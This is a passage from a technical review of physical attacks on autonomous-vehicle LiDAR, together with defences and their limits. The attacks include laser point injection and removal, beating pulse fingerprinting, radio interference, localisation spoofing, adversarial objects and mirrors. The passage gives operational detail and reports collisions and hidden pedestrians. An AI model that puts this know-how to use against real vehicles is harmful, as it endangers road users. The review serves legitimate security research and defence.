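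Small timing errors still displace the fake points. With a well-calibrated laser, Sato and colleagues placed single points to within about 10 cm, but the whole pattern also shifted by about 35 cm from scan to scan. If those shifts are independent and the sensor scans ten times a second, a phantom meant to stand still would typically appear to move at almost 5 m/s before the tracker smooths its motion.

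### Erasing real points

An attacker can erase a real point by replacing it with one that the software throws away. LiDARs and driving software usually discard returns from very close by, which tend to be inaccurate or to come from the car's own roof. For the sensor that Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues attacked, the limit was 90 cm in Apollo and 40 cm in Autoware, another open-source driving system. Their attack makes a strong false echo arrive almost as soon as the sensor fires, within 6 nanoseconds for a 90 cm limit. The sensor keeps this echo instead of the weaker real one, and the filter then deletes it, so no point is left in that direction. The attacker must synchronise with the sensor but doesn't need a precise pattern, because any distance below the limit works. The attack also worked when the sensor recorded two echoes per pulse.

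Another method swamps the receiver with light. An early version used a continuous beam and hid a metal plate of 41 by 42 cm for less than four seconds. Sato and colleagues used rapid pulses instead and called the method high-frequency removal. If the attacker's pulses arrive at intervals of T, the sensor picks one up during almost every measurement, and the distance it records is random:

r′ is uniformly distributed between 0 and cT/2

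The attack moves each real point to a random position along its beam or out of the sensor's range, so a car's points become scattered noise. The attacker doesn't need to know when the sensor fires.

Software can do little to repair such a scan, because the points contain almost no trace of the original scene. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) therefore proposes rebuilding the scene from the full waveform, the light signal that the receiver measures over time, instead of the finished points.

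### From 60 points to a whole car

Cao and colleagues (2019) could inject points across an angle of only about 8 degrees. They first tried simple patterns from earlier work, such as a false wall, but none made Apollo report an obstacle. They then used their knowledge of Apollo's network to optimise the points' positions. This alone succeeded 30% of the time, and adding a search over many starting positions raised the success rate to about 75%. In tests with recorded drives in Apollo's simulator, the false obstacles triggered emergency braking and kept a car from moving off at a traffic light. Sun and colleagues later used sparse patterns that required no knowledge of the network.

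Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues widened the affected area to 45 degrees. Outdoors, with the laser 8 m from a stationary vehicle, all the LiDAR points on a pedestrian disappeared when the person walked into that area. The attack weakened with distance and in daylight. In simulated attacks on 200 cars and pedestrians from KITTI, removing a slice 6 degrees wide was enough to make PointPillars miss a car, and 2 degrees was enough for a pedestrian. For Apollo, the slices had to be 15 and 3 degrees wide. Three systems that combine camera and LiDAR found 63% to 80% of the pedestrians before the attack, but at most 4% after it removed a slice 8 degrees wide.

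*PLA-LiDAR* (2023) reported injecting up to 4,200 points in chosen shapes. Its tests covered two commercial LiDARs and three detectors. Sato and colleagues later injected more than 6,500 points with a better-focused beam. They saw no large loss of points between 2 and 10 m or in daylight, and suspect that poor focusing caused the losses in earlier work.

| Study | Points injected or removed | Horizontal width | Greatest distance from laser to sensor |
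|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues (2019) | 60 | 8° | – |
| Sun and colleagues | 200 | 10° | 5 m |
| Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues | about 4,000 | 45° | 10 m |
| *PLA-LiDAR* | 4,200 | – | 15 m |
| Sato and colleagues | over 6,500 | over 80° | 10 m |

A real car just ahead returns about 2,000 points across about 15 degrees, so an attacker who controls 6,500 points can draw the entire car and no longer needs the detector to accept one with few points. Occlusion checks such as CARLO would then have little to detect. However, Sato and colleagues could inject a chosen pattern into only one of the seven sensors on which they measured injection, the Velodyne VLP-16 from 2016, which nearly all the earlier attacks had also used.

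### What newer sensors prevent

Many newer LiDARs randomise when they fire each pulse. Manufacturers introduced this timing randomisation to keep LiDARs on nearby cars from interfering with one another. It also keeps attackers from synchronising their lasers with the sensor, because they cannot predict when the next pulse will leave. They may still create false points, but at the wrong distance, and they cannot reliably place echoes below the sensor's minimum distance.

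Other sensors use pulse fingerprinting. They send pulses in pairs, vary the gap between the two, and accept an echo only if it has the same gap. This also blocks synchronised attacks, although false pulses sometimes match by chance.

High-frequency removal still works against sensors that randomise their pulse timing, because the attacker's pulses arrive all the time. Sato and colleagues measured how many real points the attack removed from each sensor's data.

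| Sensor | Protection | Points removed | Share removed in the affected area | Horizontal width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | None | 5,358 | 78.1% | 85.8° |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | None | 8,778 | 72.2% | 76.0° |
| Livox Horizon | Timing randomisation | 19,200 | 79.9% | 81.7° |
| Robosense Helios | Timing randomisation | 4,108 | 24.8% | 103.4° |
| Intel L515 | Timing randomisation | 206,000 | 91.3% | 70.0° |
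| Ouster OS1-32 | Timing randomisation | 28 | 43.8% | 0.72° |
| Hesai XT32 | Fingerprinting | 113 | 2.1% | 34.2° |

The OS1-32 result is weak evidence about timing randomisation because the attackers lacked a laser that matched the sensor's unusual wavelength. In the middle of the Helios's very tall field of view, where other road users appear, the attack removed about the same share of points as on other sensors. In a test with real parked vehicles, high-frequency removal made Apollo's detector miss five cars for more than ten seconds.

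The VLP-32c has neither protection, but its design still limits the patterns an attacker can create. It fires two lasers at once, so a false pulse reaches both receivers and creates two points at the same distance. This prevents an attacker from drawing detailed shapes, but they can still create a flat wall.

Timing randomisation is more useful against injection. Sato and colleagues simulated a false car up to 14 m ahead in a KITTI scene, added the errors they expected for each sensor, and counted the attack as successful if any detected box overlapped the false car. Against PointPillars trained on KITTI, the attack always succeeded without randomisation, but the average success rate fell to 30% across five sensors with randomisation. The sensor with the weakest randomisation varied its firing time by a standard deviation of 5 nanoseconds, which should move a point by about 0.75 m. The simulation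 used 1.5 m, so it may overstate how well that sensor resists injection.

The detector's training data mattered at least as much. With the same randomisation, the average success rate was 16% for PointPillars trained on Waymo data, 90% for the Lyft version and 100% for the nuScenes version. The last two versions could recognise the car from only ten of its points. Training on Lyft or nuScenes had protected PointPillars from Shadow Hack's empty patches of road but left it most exposed to injected points.

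Fingerprinting, by contrast, protects better against removal than injection. About 100 points of a false car can get through by chance, and when the simulation included only those points, injection success fell by an average of 3%. But an attacker who can remove only about 100 points leaves most of a nearby car visible, and removal success fell by an average of 63%. More complex fingerprints would block more false pulses but would need more laser pulses per measurement. Eye-safety rules limit the total power, and Sato and colleagues estimate that dividing it among N pulses reduces the sensor's range by a factor of √N, so four pulses would halve the range.

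They also ran Apollo in a simulator, driving at 40 km/h towards a stationary car. With high-frequency removal starting 10 m away, one run in ten ended in a collision on the VLP-32c and none did on the other three sensors tested. When removal started at 18 m or more, every run ended in a collision on all the sensors except the XT32. The XT32, the one with fingerprinting, never had a collision. At 40 km/h, a car covers 18 m in 1.6 seconds, so the attack had to last only about 16 scans. On the Helios, the car ahead briefly reappeared in one run, but too late for Apollo to avoid a collision.

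### Aiming at a car 110 m away

A real attack must also keep the laser on a sensor that may be only a few centimetres wide and moving quickly. Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues mounted a LiDAR on a car and drove it at about 5 km/h towards a traffic cone 5 m ahead. They tracked the LiDAR with a camera and turned the laser to follow it. The attack removed all of the cone's points 83.6% of the time and at least 90% of them 92.7% of the time. They attributed the failures to imprecise aiming.

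In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tested a tracking method that uses an image detector trained to recognise a LiDAR in ordinary camera pictures. The detector found the LiDAR every time at 5 m but never at 10 m or beyond. They instead used an infrared camera, which picks up the laser light that every LiDAR must emit. Indoors, the camera found three types of sensor in at least 90% of trials at distances up to 20 m. On the road, it could follow a sensor from 110 m away.

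A motor then turns the laser towards the sensor. At 100 m, an aiming error of one degree puts the beam 1.7 m off target, so the researchers also used a wider beam. In runs at 60 km/h, with a pedestrian 20 to 30 m ahead of the car, the wide beam removed 97% of the pedestrian's LiDAR points and a narrower one removed 61%. The system turns only from side to side, so the road must be straight and flat, and the attacker must know the sensor's height.

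Sato and colleagues also found a way past fingerprinting. If the sensor accepts gaps between pulses that are wrong by up to Tα, and the attacker's pulses are TA apart, they model the chance of a match as

P = min(1, Tα/TA)

Firing pulses closer together therefore works better, but doing so continuously overheats the laser and weakens it. The new version fires rapidly only while the sensor is scanning the target object, so the laser can cool during the rest of each scan. The attacker must know roughly where the sensor is pointing but does not need exact synchronisation. Indoors at 2 m, the attack removed at least 96% of the points in a 20-degree-wide area on two sensors with fingerprinting, compared with about 20% for ordinary high-frequency removal. Outdoors, it hid a parked car 12 m from a stationary XT32 in 98% of scans over 15 seconds.

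### Hiding a pedestrian from a car at 60 km/h

For the moving test, Sato and colleagues set up the laser on a rented private road, 2 m from the driving lane. A pedestrian stood 10 m from the laser and also 2 m from the lane. A person drove a car with a LiDAR on its roof towards the pedestrian and laser, four times at each of six speeds from 10 to 60 km/h. The researchers ran a detector on the recorded scans. They used high-frequency removal on the Livox Horizon, which has timing randomisation, and the new version on the Hesai AT128, which has fingerprinting.

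The table shows the share of scans in which the detector missed the pedestrian while the car was moving at 60 km/h. The columns without an attack come from separate drives.

| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, attack | Horizon, no attack | AT128, attack | AT128, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
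| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

The Horizon results are strong evidence that speed alone doesn't protect a car. The attack's success rate at 20 to 30 m stayed between 96% and 100% at all six speeds. Sato and colleagues give a braking distance of 20 m at 60 km/h, not counting reaction time, so the attack hid the pedestrian until a car could no longer stop in time. If misses are independent and the sensor scans ten times a second, the detector would have about a one-in-five chance of detecting the pedestrian at least once between 30 and 20 m, though a single detection wouldn't necessarily be enough for the tracker to register the pedestrian.

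The evidence is much weaker for the AT128. Within 30 m, its detector missed the pedestrian about half the time even without an attack, so the 50% miss rate under attack at 20 to 30 m shows no effect. Farther away, the attack clearly worked. But if the pedestrian reappears at 40 m, a car that needs 20 m to brake still has 20 m, or 1.2 seconds, to react. The researchers attribute much of the drop in the attack's success at close range to scans in which their equipment failed to pick up the sensor's light, but the poor detection without an attack makes it hard to tell how much those scans mattered.

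The team also injected a false wall at a fixed place on the road while the car approached at 60 km/h. They used the older VLP-32c, whose firing sequence an attacker can predict. The wall averaged 248 points when it was 50 to 60 m ahead of the car, 1,016 at 20 to 30 m and 410 within 10 m. The injected points reached the scan, but the high-speed test didn't measure whether a car would brake for them.

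### What a self-driving vehicle did

Sato and colleagues tested the driving response separately, on a small self-driving vehicle controlled by Autoware. The vehicle had a VLP-32c LiDAR and detected objects with a simple program that groups nearby points, not with a neural network. It started 40 m from the laser.

For the removal test, the researchers placed an inflatable car the size of an SUV in the test vehicle's path and limited the vehicle's speed to 5 km/h. The vehicle stopped 7 m before the inflatable car when there was no attack, but during the attack it didn't detect the inflatable car and drove into it. In the injection test, the vehicle was travelling at up to 15 km/h when the false wall appeared. It stopped in front of the wall and stayed there as long as the attack continued.

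The experiments show that spoofing can work on moving sensors, not only parked ones. One set hid a pedestrian from a LiDAR on a fast car and the other made a self-driving vehicle crash or stop, but no test did both. Sato and colleagues think a high-speed crash is very likely feasible, but the crash they produced involved an old sensor, simple detection software and a vehicle at walking pace. The driving tests did not include robotaxis, whose makers often design their own sensors. Before publishing, the researchers informed companies that use LiDAR in highly automated cars.

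Cost is a smaller obstacle to laser attacks than earlier critics assumed. The system's components cost about $2,300, and the laboratory instruments and laptop used to run it cost another $11,400. The attacker also needs suitable ground beside the road and a clear view of the approaching car.

High-frequency removal leaves a conspicuous patch of random points, which could help the car detect the attack. Sato and colleagues suggest that software should look for this randomness and slow the car down when it appears. Slowing down wouldn't reveal the hidden pedestrian, but it would shorten the braking distance, since a car at half the speed needs only a quarter of the distance to brake. *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025), a journal follow-up, covers both carrying out these attacks and detecting them.

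### Interference without a laser

A LiDAR's electronics can also pick up radio-frequency signals. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) describes attacks that use electromagnetic interference to disturb the circuit that receives the echoes, the monitoring sensors inside the device, or the parts that steer the beam. The interference affects even LiDARs that have passed strict electromagnetic compatibility tests.

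*PhantomLiDAR* reports tests of radio interference on five sensors. The interference distorted measured distances by up to 10 cm, removed points, and injected points at positions the attackers could control. A 10 cm error hardly changes a car's apparent position, but it can disturb the car's estimated speed. The signal enters the electronics directly, so a filter that blocks unwanted light would not stop it. But radio waves spread out much more than a laser beam, so reaching a passing car from the roadside would take far more power.

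### Moving the car on its own map

Many self-driving vehicles also use LiDAR to work out where they are. The software compares each scan with a map and looks for the position and heading at which the two fit best. In a simple version, this scan matching solves

minimise over T: Σ ‖T(pᵢ) − qᵢ‖²

where pᵢ is a point in the scan, qᵢ the matching point on the map and T the shift and rotation that place the scan on the map. False points pull T in the wrong direction. If an attacker moves a fifth of the matched points 1 m to the left and the match allows only sideways shifts, the estimated position is wrong by 20 cm. Practical systems try to ignore points that fit badly, so random noise is less effective than a pattern that resembles part of the surroundings.

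In *Random Spoofing Attack against LiDAR-Based Scan Matching SLAM*, Fukunaga and Sugawara (2024) simulated an attack that adds random false points to the LiDAR scans used for simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM). They gave the simulated attacker the abilities they had measured in physical tests. According to *SLAMSpoof* (2025), such random attacks have little effect on the estimated position along or across the road.

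*SLAMSpoof* instead targets places where scan matching is already weak. In a tunnel with smooth walls, for example, the scan fixes the vehicle's sideways position but gives little information about how far along the tunnel it is. The attack finds such places with a Scan Matching Vulnerability Score, which measures how easily false points could upset the match at each location. It was the first to spoof a LiDAR-equipped robot's position estimate in the real world during a long drive. The attack assumes a vehicle on a fixed route, such as an autonomous bus, that finds its position from LiDAR alone. Many cars also use satellite navigation and inertial sensors, so the result doesn't directly apply to them.

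Attacks are harder on busy streets because the software has many features to match. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) change the injected shape over time so that the false points mislead successive matches. They report much higher success in cities and indoors than earlier methods achieved.

An attack on localisation may not need to be as persistent as one that hides an obstacle. Under Zhang, Luo and colleagues' rules for sensor attacks, hiding an obstacle causes a collision only if it stays hidden in nearly every scan while the car is close to it. A localisation attack can make the car drift even if it is interrupted more often. Both rules assume that the car relies mainly on LiDAR.

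Nagata and colleagues also propose a defence, ISD-SLAM, which checks the LiDAR position against inertial dead reckoning, an estimate of the vehicle's movement based on measured acceleration and rotation. A laser cannot alter these measurements. ISD-SLAM detected the spoofing attacks accurately, including D-SLAMSpoof, and reduced the resulting position error. Inertial estimates are most reliable over short periods. A constant acceleration error of 0.05 m/s² adds 2.5 cm to the estimated position after one second but 2.5 m after ten, so a sudden false shift is much easier to catch than a slow drift.

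## Can ordinary objects and mirrors deceive LiDAR without being noticed?

Objects and mirrors reflect the sensor's own pulses, so the timing randomisation and pulse fingerprinting that hinder laser attacks do not work against them. A roadside object also needs no aiming as the car approaches, but people can usually see it.

### A rooftop load that hides the car

The earliest such objects hid only themselves. In *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), researchers optimised a shape over many positions and orientations, 3D-printed it and drove past it with a LiDAR. Apollo's detector missed it in all 36 scans. The detector also missed an ordinary box in 6 of 18 scans, so some of the misses probably occurred because small objects are hard to detect.

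Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, looked for one shape that would hide any car carrying it on the roof. They chose the roof because traffic rarely blocks the view of it and because people already carry furniture and canoes there. The shape is a mesh, a surface of small triangles. It starts as a ball with 162 corners, called vertices, and the attack moves each one:

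vᵢ = R(vᵢ⁰ + Δvᵢ) + t

Here vᵢ⁰ is the vertex's starting position and Δvᵢ its own shift, while R and t rotate and shift the whole mesh. A program then traces rays from the sensor's position, at the same angles as the LiDAR that recorded the scene. Wherever a ray hits the mesh, the program adds a point to the scan. The detector processes the result, and the attack adjusts the vertices to minimise

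L = −Σ IoU(y*, y) · log(1 − s) + λ · Σ ‖δᵢ‖²

The first sum covers every box y that the detector proposes near the car. IoU is the overlap between that box and the car's true box y*, and s is the detector's confidence. A box with an overlap of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.9 adds 1.84 to the loss, but only 0.18 if its confidence drops to 0.2. The second sum keeps the surface smooth by penalising δᵢ, the offset of each vertex from the centre of its neighbours.

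Some detectors contain steps that gradients cannot pass through. For these, Tu and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best shape from each round and makes new candidates by mixing and randomly altering old ones. It worked almost as well as the gradient-based method on a detector that allowed both methods.

They tested the shapes on KITTI scans. An attack succeeded if the detector found the car with an overlap above 70% before the attack but not afterward. Their main target was PIXOR, a 2018 detector that represents the scene as a grid seen from above and records which cells contain points. A second version also records how densely the points fill each cell.

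| Detector | Shape optimised for this detector | Shape optimised for PIXOR |
|---|---|---|
| PIXOR | 77.3% | 77.3% |
| PIXOR with point density | 80.9% | 66.0% |
| PointPillars | 57.5% | 8.2% |
| PointRCNN | 32.3% | 20.1% |

PointRCNN can propose a box from every point, so the attack has to suppress many more proposals when the car is close to the sensor, and at that range it almost never succeeded. The way a detector groups its points also mattered. PIXOR became much harder to fool when Tu and colleagues gave it the vertical columns of PointPillars and kept the rest of the network.

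They also altered everyday objects, moving each vertex by at most 3 cm. A couch on the roof hid the car 23.3% of the time when unaltered and 68.6% when altered. The rate rose from 26.9% to 59.5% for a canoe and from 14.1% to 23.3% for a chair. The results for unaltered objects suggest a safety problem even without an attacker.

The problem was fairly easy to reduce. Tu and colleagues retrained PIXOR on scenes with random shapes on car roofs, then optimised a new attack against the retrained version. The new attack succeeded 14.4% of the time, and PIXOR's average precision on ordinary scenes rose slightly, from 74.37 to 74.92.

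The rooftop shape was not built or scanned with a real sensor. The simulation also kept the original points behind the object, although a real object would block some of them. The work is now mainly of historical interest, because it tested detectors from 2018 and 2019 and simple retraining removed most of the effect.

### Where the object hangs can matter more than its shape

Precisely shaped objects are hard to make and can look odd. In *Can We Use Arbitrary Objects to Attack LiDAR Perception in Autonomous Driving?*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2021) asked whether ordinary objects would work if the attacker placed them well. Detectors learn a car's outline from where points are present or absent. A few extra points near the car's edge can distort that outline, whatever object produces them.

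Their method simulates small clusters of points at random sets of locations above the target car. For each set X, it records L(X), the detector's highest remaining confidence that the car is there. It then scores each location x in the most damaging sets:

W(x) = exp(L₀ − L(X)) · mean of exp(L(X without Xₙ) − L(X))

L₀ is the confidence before the attack, and the mean is over random groups Xₙ that contain x. Suppose the full set lowers the confidence from 0.9 to 0.4. If removing a group that contains x raises it to 0.7 on average, x scores e^0.5 · e^0.3, or about 2.2. If removing these groups changes nothing, x scores about 1.6. The method keeps high-scoring locations and discards as many others as it can while keeping the car hidden. The attacker needs the detector's output but not its internals.

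In 200 KITTI scenes, the attack hid the target car from PIXOR 77% to 93% of the time, depending on how many locations the search tried at once. The highest rate required an average of 5.3 objects per scene, compared with 3.1 for the lowest. More than half of the successful attacks needed at most two objects. Moving the clusters by up to 40 cm hardly changed the success rate, and larger clusters raised it.

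In a physical test, Zhu and colleagues flew two commercial drones near a car while a vehicle with a LiDAR drove towards it. The attack succeeded 88.5% of the time. This is stronger evidence than Tu and colleagues' simulations, because real objects hid a car from a real, moving sensor. But the attacker has to compute fixed positions for a particular scene in advance, so the method is better suited to hiding a parked or waiting car than one in moving traffic.

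The 93% result also dates from 2021 and covers only one old detector. The underlying idea is better supported than the number, because randomly chosen everyday objects also hid pedestrians in the later OBJVANISH experiments.

### One object that both camera and LiDAR miss

A camera should still detect a car with a couch on its roof. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, therefore designed an object that both sensors' networks would miss. Changing an object's shape alters both the point cloud and the camera image, while paint alters the image but barely affects the shape that LiDAR measures.

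One attack started with a mesh of a traffic cone, a bench or a toy car, and altered its shape to minimise the sum of the LiDAR and camera networks' confidence scores. A program rendered each altered shape as LiDAR points and as pixels for the two networks to process. If neither network detects the object, no rule for combining their results can recover it.

Apollo's cells were an obstacle, because a point is either inside a cell or outside it and a tiny movement usually changes nothing. The attack replaces this sharp boundary with a smooth weight along each axis:

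w = ½ · (1 − tanh(μ(|Δ| − ℓ/2)))

Δ is the point's distance from the cell's centre along that axis, ℓ is the cell's length and μ is the steepness of the boundary. The weight is close to 1 inside the cell and close to 0 outside, and multiplying the weights for the three axes gives the point's share in the cell. For example, a point 20, 30 and 10 cm from the centre of a cell 1 m wide lies fully inside it, but ordinary interpolation gives it a share of only 0.8 · 0.7 · 0.9, or 0.504. The steeper formula gives almost exactly 1 and still provides a gradient.

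With each object placed 7 m ahead in 100 KITTI scenes, both networks missed the altered cone and bench every time and the toy car in 91% to 97% of scenes, depending on the network. Random changes of about the same average size worked only 8% of the time, so the optimisation mattered. A cone optimised for a range of positions stayed hidden more than 95% of the time at distances from 5 to 35 m.

The physical tests each covered only part of the attack:

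| Test | Altered object | Ordinary object |
|---|---|---|
| Full-size cube on a road, LiDAR only | Detected in 1 of 108 scans | Detected in 84 of 99 scans |
| Miniature cone, LiDAR and camera | Both networks missed it at 18 of 20 positions | Detected at 19 of 20 positions |
| Full-size cone in a simulator, Apollo driving at 30 km/h | 100 collisions in 100 runs | No collisions in 100 runs |

The miniature cone stood at a distance equivalent to 3 to 3.5 m at full size. Cao, Wang and colleagues give a braking distance of 7 m at about 40 km/h, so the test was too close to show that a car at that speed would fail to detect the cone while it could still stop. In the simulator, the object stayed undetected for the whole approach, but it was not tested on a real self-driving car.

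The researchers also assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the networks. About 75% of their objects still worked when tested on other combinations of networks. They tested systems that process camera and LiDAR data separately and combine the results by fixed rules, not networks that fuse the data internally. The best defence they tried still let 66% of attacks through. Unlike a rooftop load, the object hides only itself, so the danger depends on what happens when a car hits it.

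### How a mirror creates a phantom

Most surfaces scatter a laser pulse in many directions, and some of the light returns to the sensor. A mirror reflects nearly all of it in one direction. If that light hits another object, a little of it can come back by way of the mirror. The LiDAR assumes that the pulse travelled in a straight line, so it records a distance of

r = a + b

where a is the distance from the sensor to the mirror and b the distance from the mirror to the object. If the mirror is 8 m away and the object 6 m from the mirror, the light travels 28 m in about 93 nanoseconds. The LiDAR records a point 14 m away along the original beam, even if the road there is empty.

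The false point is the object's mirror image. For an object at q and a mirror that passes through m with a perpendicular direction n of length 1, the image is at

q′ = q − 2((q − m) · n) n

Suppose the sensor is at (0, 0), the mirror at (8, 0) and the object at (8, 6), so that the mirror turns the beam through a right angle. The formula gives an apparent position of (14, 0), 14 m straight ahead of the sensor. A flat mirror preserves the shape and size of a reflected car, but the sensor detects only the part that fits within the mirror's edges.

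A mirror placed in front of an object can also hide it by reflecting the beams elsewhere. Shadow Hack's mirrored sheet used only this effect, to create an empty patch on the road.

### What mirrors did to a real car

In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) tested both effects outdoors with a LiDAR on the roof of a car. To hide an object, they parked the car 4 m from a traffic cone and put a mirror between them. The cone's points disappeared at every mirror angle they tried, and Autoware marked its position as free space.

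The sensor did not move in this test, and the software did not drive. The mirror also stood in front of the cone, so a car that continued as if the road were clear would hit the mirror first. Guesmi and Shafique consider hiding an object far more dangerous than creating a phantom, because a missed car can lead to a fatal collision. The mirror experiments provide much less evidence for hiding objects than for creating phantoms.

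To add an object, the researchers put mirrors at the corner of a junction and drove towards them at 8 km/h. The mirrors reflected the car's own side, so its LiDAR detected a phantom copy of the car in the path of its turn. More mirror area produced a denser phantom. Autoware's detector labelled the phantom from the smallest mirror "unknown" with low confidence. It labelled the phantom a car with 65% confidence when the mirror was larger, and with 74% confidence when it was largest.

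Yahia and colleagues then let Autoware drive, and in every successful attack it stopped for the phantom. With the mirror at one angle, the phantom appeared before the turn. At another, it appeared at very short range when the car had almost completed the turn, and the car stopped sharply. Unlike most placed-object studies, this one showed a real vehicle changing its driving. But it is unclear from the phrase "every successful attack" how often the attack failed, and a car can stop from 8 km/h in about half a metre.

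In a CARLA simulation of the danger to traffic behind, a car braked from over 25 km/h to a standstill in about a second, and the car following crashed into it. The same happened with phantoms of roughly 200, 55 and 25 points. The simulation added a cloud of points at the position predicted by a formula but did not remove the real points that a mirror would block.

### MirrorGuard and its three cues

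In November 2026, a group including three of the same researchers published *MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026), which describes defensive software that deletes a phantom's points before they reach the detector. The software relies on three physical consequences of a reflection.

The line from the sensor to each phantom point must cross the mirror. For a suspected mirror through m and a point at p, the program calculates

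k = (m · n) / (p · n)

In the earlier example, k is 8/14, or about 0.57, so the line meets the mirror's plane 57% of the way to the phantom. If k is between 0 and 1 and the line crosses the plane within the mirror's edges, the point could be a reflection.

Another cue is that a solid board blocks the view behind it, so the sensor cannot have measured a point there directly. The program could rule out such points with certainty if it knew the board's edges exactly, but beams have some width and can partly miss the board and reach what is behind it.

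The phantom should also look dark, because its light reflects off the mirror twice. If the mirror reflects a share ρ of the light, ρ² remains after both reflections, so a mirror that reflects 90% leaves 81%. The measured phantoms had only 14% to 17% of the reflectivity of other surfaces at the same distance. Most of the darkness probably came from the reflected car's paint and the angle of its surfaces rather than the mirror.

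MirrorGuard checks for large, flat, upright surfaces and structures that appear behind them, and requires these cues to persist over several scans. On nine real recordings of Yahia and colleagues' attack, it removed 96.31% of the phantom points, and 98.30% of the points it removed were reflections. It wrongly removed 483 of the 22.9 million other points in the scans.

The first cue alone achieved a precision of only 58.40%, because many real objects appear to lie behind flat surfaces. Leaving out the opacity cue lowered the full system's precision to 95.6%, while leaving out the darkness cue lowered the share of phantom points it removed to 89.2%.

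Bouferroum and colleagues also measured how the phantom affected Autoware's perception. Without MirrorGuard, Autoware's detector classified the phantom as a car in only 13 of 216 scans, so the confidence scores of 65% and 74% describe the attack at its best. But Autoware also brakes for unidentified obstacles. In the recordings with the largest mirror, a simpler method that groups nearby points detected an obstacle in the car's path in 41 of 85 scans without MirrorGuard, and in only one with it.

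The researchers tested the effect on driving only in simulation. Autoware stopped for the phantom in all 20 attack drives without the MirrorGuard defence and in none of the 20 with it. In five further drives with a car behind, the car behind crashed every time without the defence and never with it.

Earlier defences did poorly on the real recordings. CARLO missed all 191 phantoms, as did ADoPT, which checks whether points stay consistent over time. Shadow-Catcher could not distinguish the phantoms from real vehicles. The mirror probably blocks the beams CARLO would need to detect the empty space.

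Waiting for confirmation delayed the data in the simulated drives: points from suspicious directions reached Autoware 0.73 seconds after their scan, compared with 0.13 seconds for the rest. A real pedestrian in one of those directions would show up equally late, and a car at 20 km/h travels about 4 m in 0.73 seconds.

An attacker who knows the three cues could try to make the phantom brighter. When the researchers roughly doubled its brightness in the recordings, MirrorGuard removed 89.30% of the phantom's points. In ten simulated drives with the brighter phantom, the car still did not stop.

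MirrorGuard covers only phantoms made by a single flat, stationary mirror. It does not address mirrors that hide objects, curved or moving mirrors, or light that bounces off a second mirror. Bouferroum and colleagues mention one moving-mirror attack, MirrorDrift, which disturbs a vehicle's estimate of its own position. They did not test in rain, fog or different lighting, and they did not systematically test glass façades or wet roads. All nine recordings used one site and one kind of mirror, so 96.31% is not yet a reliable estimate for other streets.

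### Who would notice?

These attacks look very different to a passer-by, to someone viewing the scan and in the car's own checks. Cao, Wang and colleagues tested how people react to the object itself. The table's other entries about people are judgements based on what the attacks put in the scene.

| Attack | A person at the scene | A person viewing the scan | Automatic checks |
|---|---|---|---|
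| Rooftop shape | Sees an odd load, or ordinary furniture | Can still recognise the car under it | Laser checks find nothing, but a camera may still detect the car |
| Ordinary objects in chosen places | Would notice hovering drones, but perhaps not a sign | Sees small clusters near a recognisable car | Laser checks find nothing, but a camera may still detect the car |
| Object for camera and LiDAR | Sees a slightly worn cone | Sees a cone-like shape | Comparing the two sensors finds no conflict |
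| Mirror that adds a phantom | Sees a mirror, unless the attacker disguises it | Sees a plausible car behind a flat board | MirrorGuard can detect it, and a camera may disagree |
| Mirror that hides an object | Sees a mirror near the hidden object | Sees what looks like open road | MirrorGuard does not cover it, but a camera may disagree |

In the study of the altered cone, 105 people with driving experience viewed it in rendered street scenes. About 60% considered it a valid traffic cone, the same share as for an ordinary cone, while fewer accepted cones with visible damage. About 40% rejected even the ordinary cone, which suggests that the images were not very realistic, but the participants had no particular reason to suspect the altered one.

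Every check inside the car could fail to flag the cone, because its LiDAR points are real reflections and the camera and LiDAR networks both miss it, so their outputs match. Nearby drivers would see the cone but could not tell that the car had missed it.

Mirrors are easier to catch by comparing sensors, because a camera shows no car where the LiDAR reports a phantom. Yahia and colleagues warn that a car cannot simply trust the camera, which may miss a real obstacle in the dark. When they also tried a thermal camera, the mirror that hid the cone showed up as a cool patch against the road, and the spot where the LiDAR reported a phantom was no warmer than its surroundings. Hot weather or dirt on the lens can weaken those signs.

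An attacker may not need to deceive the sensors. Bouferroum and colleagues cite earlier work in which ordinary objects beside the road, such as cardboard boxes, made cautious planning software stop a car permanently.

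## What is lost between a computed attack and a real sensor?

Many computed attacks depend on exact detail, often a shift of a few centimetres in a few dozen points, whereas a cardboard box can stop a cautious car whatever its exact shape. The sensor samples the scene coarsely and with some error, and the software corrects the measurements, sorts them into cells and compares them over time. Each step can remove the detail an attack relies on, although some remove less than one might expect.

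### Where the beams fall

Suppose an attacker's program takes a point on the back of a car 20 m away and moves it 2 cm to the left. The columns of Waymo's roof sensor are 0.1358 degrees apart, so at 20 m the gap between them is

20 m · tan(0.1358°) ≈ 4.7 cm

The sensor has no beam to measure the moved point, which lies less than halfway to the next column. The rows are even farther apart, about 11 cm at this distance if the 64 beams are evenly spaced over 20 degrees.

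A real surface that slides 2 cm sideways can still affect the scan, but only by changing the distances measured along the existing beams. Those distances stay the same if the surface is flat and faces the sensor squarely, and change by 2 cm if it slopes at 45 degrees. At the edge of the car, each row of beams has about a 42% chance (2/4.7) of gaining or losing a point.

*A Realistic Multi-Modal Attack for LiDAR Systems* (Lee, Bae and colleagues, 2025), a conference poster, points out that many attacks on data files ignore the sensor's vertical resolution and range. The poster proposes a method that stays within both limits, but it reports no results.

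### One point per beam

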